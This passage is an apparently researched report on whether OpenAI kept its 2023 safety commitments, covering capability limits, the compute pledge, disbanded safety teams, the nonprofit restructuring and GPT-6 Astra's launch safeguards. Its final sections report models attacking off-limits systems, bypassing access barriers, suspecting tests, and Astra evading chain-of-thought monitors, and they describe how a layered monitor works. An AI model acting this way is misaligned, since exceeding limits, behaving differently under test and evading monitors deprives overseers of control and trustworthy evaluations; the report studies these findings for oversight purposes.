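Even so, publishing the scores had a downside for OpenAI, since they show competitors how far it has got. Several of the company's frequent critics thanked it. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track" and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Another METR employee, speaking personally, was unsure whether perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

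On 30 November Altman and Brockman made the idea a company position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It sets out two principles. Limits should be placed on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers should also have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold, the first of which should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

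The proposal left out most of what an agreement would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

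OpenAI has now named a measure and published its own data, neither of which it did in 2023, but the proposal doesn't yet restrict OpenAI. Altman and Brockman argued that rules have to be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own training pause in September. The company's Preparedness Framework already reflected the same worry, in a clause that lets OpenAI relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them.

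### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's essay, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but had three objections to using it as a limit.

The first is that it misses half of the training. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as programming and mathematics, which can make a model much more capable with almost no change in loss. Kaplan showed this with OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's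 Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

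OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart. The arrival of reasoning models would hardly have counted toward a limit on loss. Pretraining has mattered more again since GPT-5.3, so loss may work better as a measure for the next few models than it would have for the last few.

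Kaplan's second objection is that the score is easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Even without gaming, two companies' scores can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. To adopt a common limit, the labs would have to agree on a common test and keep its material out of all their training data.

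His third objection is that a badly designed limit could make models more dangerous. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

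Kaplan wants developers to track not only loss but also how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the figures. Pachocki had also called for "other measurements", so the two are closer than some headlines suggest. They disagree mainly about how much loss should count.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This undermines Altman's original idea of limiting compute. A duty to report training runs above that level, like the one in Biden's executive order, would not have covered these models.

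Both companies have acted without waiting for a shared limit. In late November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and its rivals have promised nothing in return.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law is the main practical obstacle to a joint limit. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back a better product is close to a classic example. Good intentions may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

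On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

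The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement. Four executives' public praise for the same idea is weak evidence of one, particularly as they settled no limit, date or penalty. The case against them would be much stronger if they had agreed on those terms, as OpenAI now proposes. OpenAI would do better to treat the lawsuit as a warning about that proposal than as a serious judgement on the earlier public statements.

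The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A limit set by law would avoid the antitrust problem. OpenAI has moved closer to asking for one, but the binding rules it called for in September did not include a limit on pace.

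Amodei proposed a waiver in which the US government would mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, by giving the companies some assurance that it would not treat the talks as illegal. This would not protect the labs in Europe, and Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that there is nobody there to ask for a waiver.

Critics of the big technology companies dislike the idea for a different reason. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and said that safety talks could go ahead under another structure. Their suspicion is understandable, since companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to develop their products could easily start discussing prices or customers too.

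Altman said in September that work on safety need not wait for an antitrust waiver. He was right about much of that work. The Forum has shared information since 2025 without a waiver, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without one. Antitrust law is a good explanation for why OpenAI has not signed a joint limit, but not for why it hasn't named the limit it would accept, which it could do alone.

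### The pledge to help a rival

OpenAI's strongest statement about competitors is a clause that has been in its Charter since 2018. The clause commits OpenAI to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition. It also has not published the firmer triggers that Scott Alexander asked for in 2023, so OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival had met it.

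Anthropic is the obvious rival to which the clause might apply. Former OpenAI employees founded it, it puts safety at the centre of its public identity, and Karpf wrote in September that it was "beating OpenAI at its own game". But he was writing largely about business, and a company can have better sales or a better model without being about to build AGI. OpenAI could also answer that it is just as close. The clause applies only if the rival is going to build AGI first, so it doesn't cover a race between two developers who are level, which is probably the most dangerous kind.

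OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023. The Information reported at the time that directors approached Anthropic about a merger after the board dismissed Altman, and that Anthropic turned them down. OpenAI was in a leadership crisis, and the directors did not publicly invoke the clause.

The pledge therefore cannot be tested yet, but OpenAI's forecasts make it more pressing than it was in 2023. According to SmarterX, the company expects AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. If that is roughly right, the two-year period in the Charter may already have begun for at least one lab, and OpenAI has not said how it would determine whether it has.

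## Did OpenAI keep the resources and controls meant to put safety first?

OpenAI still has a nonprofit at the top that can stop the company from releasing a model. But the company has removed the cap on investors' returns, and it loosened its only numerical promise about safety resources after people familiar with the work said the company wasn't keeping that promise. Overall, OpenAI has departed from what it said in 2023, although the nonprofit still has a narrower form of control.

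Altman wrote in February 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. There is no agreed way to measure either kind of progress, so the statement is *not yet testable*. Outsiders can at least ask how much OpenAI invested in safety work and what happened to the people doing it.

### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Its new Superalignment team needed enough compute for all of its plans. The team intended to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. It would use AI to help people judge answers too difficult for them to check alone, search models automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods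 caught them.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the capacity it had "secured to date", so the amount was fixed while its total capacity kept growing. If OpenAI had secured 0.2 gigawatts by then, the capacity its finance chief later gave for 2023, the promise amounted to 0.04 gigawatts. The table compares the promise with the finance chief's figures for total capacity, assuming first that OpenAI provided the full fifth every year and then that it provided 5% a year.

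| Year | Total capacity | Safety's share if it gets 0.04 GW every year | Safety's share if it gets 0.01 GW every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% |

The real amounts may have been larger, because "secured" could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The shares would still have shrunk as total capacity grew. Even if those chips are counted, OpenAI could have kept its promise in 2024 with about a fifteenth of its capacity.

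### Refused requests

Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work and reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team got far less than that. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team received only a modest allocation. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but management routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

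Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike, who led the team with him, resigned two days later. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members within the company. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and set out an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI had made the pledge specifically to prepare for future models, though many researchers would defend the approach Altman and Brockman described.

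Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they largely agreed with one another and with what Leike wrote under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is good evidence that the team was short of compute. It doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, because the company had expected "many teams" to contribute to the work and may have given them some of the compute.

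### The promise changes

That summer five US senators wrote to Altman, asking first whether OpenAI planned to honour the 20% commitment, according to the letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported.

In a post on 1 August, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been committed since the previous July to using at least 20% of its computing power for "safety efforts across the entire company". The Decoder described this as reaffirming the pledge.

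Altman described a different pledge. In July 2023, OpenAI committed the 20% to controlling superintelligence and wrote that the new team's work came "in addition to existing work" on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Altman's version covers safety efforts of every kind, so the existing work can count too. For example, a filter that screens ChatGPT conversations runs all day, and OpenAI could count the compute it uses toward the 20% without devoting any to superintelligence research.

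Altman also dropped the words "secured to date". If he meant a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI has at the time, the new promise amounts to about 0.38 gigawatts in 2025, compared with 0.04 under the old one. But OpenAI has not published figures that would let anyone check whether it is keeping the promise. It now spends compute on monitoring its own models, but has not said how much of that it counts toward the promise.

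The pledge's four-year period runs until July 2027. OpenAI may already have spent the promised amount of compute on alignment, since that amount is now such a small part of its total compute. But OpenAI changed what the compute was for and closed the team it had called its main bet, so it *departed from* the pledge as written.

### The safety teams that followed

Superalignment was the first of several safety teams that OpenAI closed or broke up.

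| Team | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Learning to control AI much smarter than people | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, as its leader, Miles Brundage, left |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping AI "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" | OpenAI disbanded it by February 2026 and made its leader "chief futurist" |
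| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI usually moved members of the teams it closed to other teams. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that it did this with Mission Alignment. Since 2024, the company has said that safety work happens across all of OpenAI and that its investment in this work "will only increase over time". It first published the quoted line four days after Leike announced his resignation (OpenAI, 2024). Closing a team need not weaken safety if the same people do the same work elsewhere in the company.

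But by August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company (Fortune, 2024). A spokesperson responded that OpenAI was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not address the estimate.

More safety and ethics leaders left in the summer of 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, had already left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the departures of the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. OpenAI was replacing much of its leadership before selling shares to the public.

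The argument over Preparedness is partly about what counts as a team. The Next Web repeated the Financial Times report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added OpenAI's denial and acknowledged that it should have asked the company for comment. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had also written that senior staff in existing teams now held these responsibilities. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

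There is a decent case for OpenAI's arrangement. Specialists who sit with the engineers can act on a warning sooner, and engineers may ignore a separate team that only writes reports. But, as The Next Web points out, no single team now sees all the risks together or can be held responsible for the overall judgement.

Safety staff also lost influence in reorganisations, and they need influence to compete with product teams for chips. Kahn's sources believed Sutskever was the only person on the Superalignment team with enough standing to get it compute. Five of them said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when he voted to dismiss Altman, who was then reinstated. A sixth said the team had been short from the beginning.

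### The nonprofit and the profit cap

OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it could not raise enough money through donations. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission. Investors could make money but could not choose the board.

Under the cap, OpenAI's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. In most businesses such a limit would hardly matter, but OpenAI thought that AGI might earn far more than any company had before. An investor who had already reached the cap would gain nothing from the company taking a dangerous risk to earn more.

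On 17 November 2023 the board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within a week. Sutskever, who had given Altman the news, wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, and he and several other directors left the board.

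Legally, the nonprofit's control worked as Altman had described it in February. The directors could remove the chief executive, and no investor had a vote. But they couldn't make Altman's removal last, because most of OpenAI's value lay in employees who could leave, and its largest investor was ready to give them jobs and computers. The board did not accuse Altman of releasing a dangerous model, so the crisis was an imperfect test of the safety controls. Still, it suggests that a future board would struggle to enforce an expensive safety decision if the staff opposed it.

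OpenAI created a new control within its board, the Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024, shortly after disbanding Superalignment. Altman, the chief executive, helped lead it at first (Morris, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, 2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

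### What the 2025 restructuring changed

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, without caps on profits. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, objected. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring that October.

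The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. But the foundation also holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

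The cap is gone, and investors can now earn without limit. In return, the foundation owns part of the company whether or not profits ever reach the old cap. Which arrangement gives the nonprofit more depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the old caps added up to $1 trillion and that there were no other claims on the company:

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the old cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
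|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if AGI makes the company richer than any in history, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. New investors can also dilute the foundation's stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, calculates that the stake may have fallen to about 22.3% when OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026.

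OpenAI publicly announced the end of the cap, which it dropped because it needed money that investors would not provide under the old terms. Dropping the cap was still a clear departure from the structure that Altman had pointed to as a safeguard.

Some critics were more troubled that OpenAI removed "safely" from the description of its mission in its tax filing for 2024. The mission is now to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, wrote that this would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI says the new words serve the same goal. The wording of a tax filing probably matters less than the rules binding the directors, which now mention safety explicitly because two states insisted on it.

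### The attorneys general's conditions

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted a set of conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Jennings's conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives Bonta's in full.

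On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation. If delaying a model would cost OpenAI $5 billion but make an attack on a power grid less likely, the directors could not take the $5 billion into account. On everything else, such as prices or whether to show advertisements, they may consider profits. OpenAI has not publicly defined the limits of safety and security issues.

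The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This partly offsets the chief executive's final say under the Preparedness Framework.

The conditions don't stop the nonprofit's board from giving up its Class N shares. The board must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' written notice before agreeing to weaken the shares' powers, but the agreement does not let him veto the change. To block it, he would have to go to court, using the other powers he kept.

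Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. The campaign reviewed 20 conditions in September 2026. It rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", often because nothing public suggested otherwise. It was less sure about the other seven, but did not find a definite breach of any. These are the conditions that matter most for safety:

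| Condition | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N shares |
| The safety committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified that it had delayed models |
| The committee has a contractual right to approve safety decisions | Presumed compliant | The contract is not public |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety issues | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face break-in and other incidents |
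| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff for oversight |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Several have business ties to OpenAI |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | OpenAI had until late October |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | To be determined | No report yet |

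Not For Private Gain was written by advocates, one of whom, Nathan Calvin, had already accused OpenAI of not following its own rules on GPT-5.3-Codex. Their review is careful about what they don't know, but they had little evidence for rating the directors "potentially noncompliant". The rule governs what directors may consider, and OpenAI could suffer a terrible security failure without any director having thought about profits. Showing that the directors broke the rule would require the minutes of their meetings. Bonta sued OpenAI and the nonprofit over the Hugging Face break-in that November, but relied on other laws.

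### Does the nonprofit use its power?

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said that nobody had resisted. He did not say publicly which models were delayed or why, so it is hard to know whether the committee stopped something dangerous or asked for a few more days of tests.

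The committee's part in the Hugging Face affair is also unknown. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation, but Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs of trouble while there was still time to stop the tests.

All of the committee's members are part-time directors. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the jobs it has announced are in grants and general operations. As of September, it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", which is odd because the nonprofit's committee can halt the company's releases. The California agreement requires the company to provide reasonable staff and resources for free, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about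 what is reasonable, so the foundation can demand staff if the committee lacks them.

It would be demanding them largely from itself, however, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors serving before September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical review, adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement with Bonta, while Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. Directors whose own companies or investments depend on OpenAI's growth have a reason to want its models released on time, though none of this shows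 that a director put money before safety. The company's board decides for itself which of its members count as independent.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said at the time of the restructuring that the safety committee needed more independence, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. OpenAI has since made the committee somewhat more independent by appointing Paul Christiano to it and to the foundation's board on 9 September 2026. The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. He also advises CAISI, where he will stay out of anything involving OpenAI.

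This is a serious appointment, and it strengthens OpenAI's case. The OpenAI Foundation says it "controls OpenAI Group PBC", and formally it does. It chooses every director, its committee can stop a release, and two of the committee's members now owe no duty to the company's shareholders. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled more of the company's decisions, but it lost the only time it used that control against the chief executive.

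OpenAI can also point out that the nonprofit is far richer than it was. It started 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with assets of about $167 billion, making it the largest US charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites the same newspaper as reporting that the nonprofit gave away about $41 million in 2025 and that by early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months. One of its programmes, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, funds work to make society more resilient to AI.

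So far the grants amount to less than 1% of what the foundation owns, while a private foundation would have to pay out about 5% a year. The foundation's wealth also does little for oversight, because almost all of it is a stake in OpenAI. Whenever the safety committee delays a profitable model, it may reduce the value of its own foundation's assets. The old nonprofit would have faced a similar conflict only if profits had exceeded the cap.

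A stock market listing will put more pressure on the arrangement. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, AP (2026) reported, and its finance chief has told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. Companies that sell shares to the public have to explain who controls them, so the prospectus may be the first document to show exactly what the committee can veto.

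## Did OpenAI grow more cautious as its models became more capable?

OpenAI has *partly met* its February 2023 description of itself as "becoming increasingly cautious" as its systems got closer to AGI. In the summer of 2026 it took precautions with a model called GPT-6 Astra that it had not taken with any earlier model. It paused some training, held back its largest planned run and limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But it released Astra to the public only 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached Critical, the highest danger level in its own rules.

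### What would count as caution

People disagree about how close AGI is, so there is no date after which OpenAI should clearly have become more careful. OpenAI's closest measure of this is the self-improvement category in its Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra below High in that category, although the model scored 78% on a test made from 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI was worried instead about Astra's skill at hacking, and a model can become a very good hacker long before it is generally smarter than people.

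OpenAI's belief in gradual release makes the question even harder to answer. If releasing a series of stronger models is the cautious approach, as Altman argued in 2023, OpenAI can present either a launch or a delay as cautious. The best evidence is therefore actions that put the company at a disadvantage, such as postponing a launch, restricting access, adding expensive safeguards or stopping a training run.

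OpenAI's record before the summer of 2026 is mixed. It gave testers much less time after GPT-4, but it strengthened its safeguards, especially against biological misuse. It limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 only after the government asked. It had never announced stopping training over safety. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the pause it disclosed that August was its first.

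### From the break-in to the release

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI wrote that it fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then checked other work case by case before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release.

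Astra had no part in the break-in. But on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, and announced this the next day.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Between 19 July and about 4 August | Began a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements |
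| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical, the first model to get that rating |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI has not published the start date of the two-week pause. It could hardly have been before 19 July, when the company started investigating the break-in, and it must have been by about 4 August, because OpenAI described the pause as finished on 18 August. The pause therefore began before the finding about Astra, so the best-known precaution of the summer was a response to an accident, not to a danger level in the Preparedness Framework. In response to the finding, OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements.

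OpenAI kept the large run on hold for longer, but for less than six weeks even if it stopped the run on the day it began investigating. The run was meant for future versions of Astra, so the pause did not delay the version that OpenAI released in September. OpenAI wrote that it had separately delayed parts of that version's development and release. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

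### Was the Critical rating justified?

The 2025 framework rates a model's cybersecurity capability as Critical if the model can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a widely used web browser and on the core of an operating system. They gave the model a goal, the source code and some standard tools. They could supervise it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of the browser's protections, though in a version that lacked some of the public version's security features. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

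The security company Irregular got somewhat weaker results. In its test on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for the lower rating, but it chose the higher one, which brought more restrictions and attention. This choice is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy in February.

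### What the safeguards cost and achieved

OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses that it thought most dangerous. In August it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it covered every use of tools. The system works in stages:

1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
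2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's written reasoning, its actions and the events leading up to them.
3. If those find a probable breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, and the 30-minute rule for pausing the work applies.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If Astra used 1,000 chips to practice on training tasks, the monitors would need about 200 more. The company also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

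OpenAI also required a version of Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and even then restricted its use as a coding agent for an initial period. Such a check would protect better against a model that acts on its own than any test just before launch, because by then the model may already have been in use inside the company for months.

The results that OpenAI published for Astra are much better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, with one exception:

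| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked off-limits systems while attempting very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier in office work | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |
| Showed in its reasoning that it suspected a test, in the same coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

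The refusal figures exaggerate the difference between the two models. OpenAI built the test from prompts that its attack programs had designed to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. However, half the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them. Both scores measure only the model's own refusals, without the filters and monitors around it, and about one prompt in twelve still got past Astra.

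The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an outside tester, found more cause for concern. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and UK AISI did not know how much this affected its behaviour. The difference suggests that Astra usually respects explicit limits but is less good at inferring unstated ones.

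Apollo Research had only three days with Astra, and could read its reasoning on two of them. At the model's highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of bad behaviour it saw as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI had spent almost four weeks strengthening its safeguards, so it is disappointing that outside testers again got so little time. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, including that finding no failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings.

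The restrictions on access were clearer. In OpenAI's tests, Astra turned a known flaw into a working attack in 2.4% of cases for ordinary customers and 92% for users in Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security professionals. At launch OpenAI planned to give these abilities to a small group of testers, and to the wider programme later. Defenders also need to know whether attackers can exploit a flaw, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate security work. OpenAI also warned customers that the new monitors might interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to hacking.

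### Harder to monitor

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors rely on this reasoning to understand what the model is trying to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions", meaning mainly tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection.

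Part of the explanation is that Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI tested this by having models answer competition mathematics problems this way. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded half the time on problems that take people 3.6 minutes, and Astra did so on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, although UK AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra was also much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should contain, which is worrying because monitors are useful only if the reasoning is honest.

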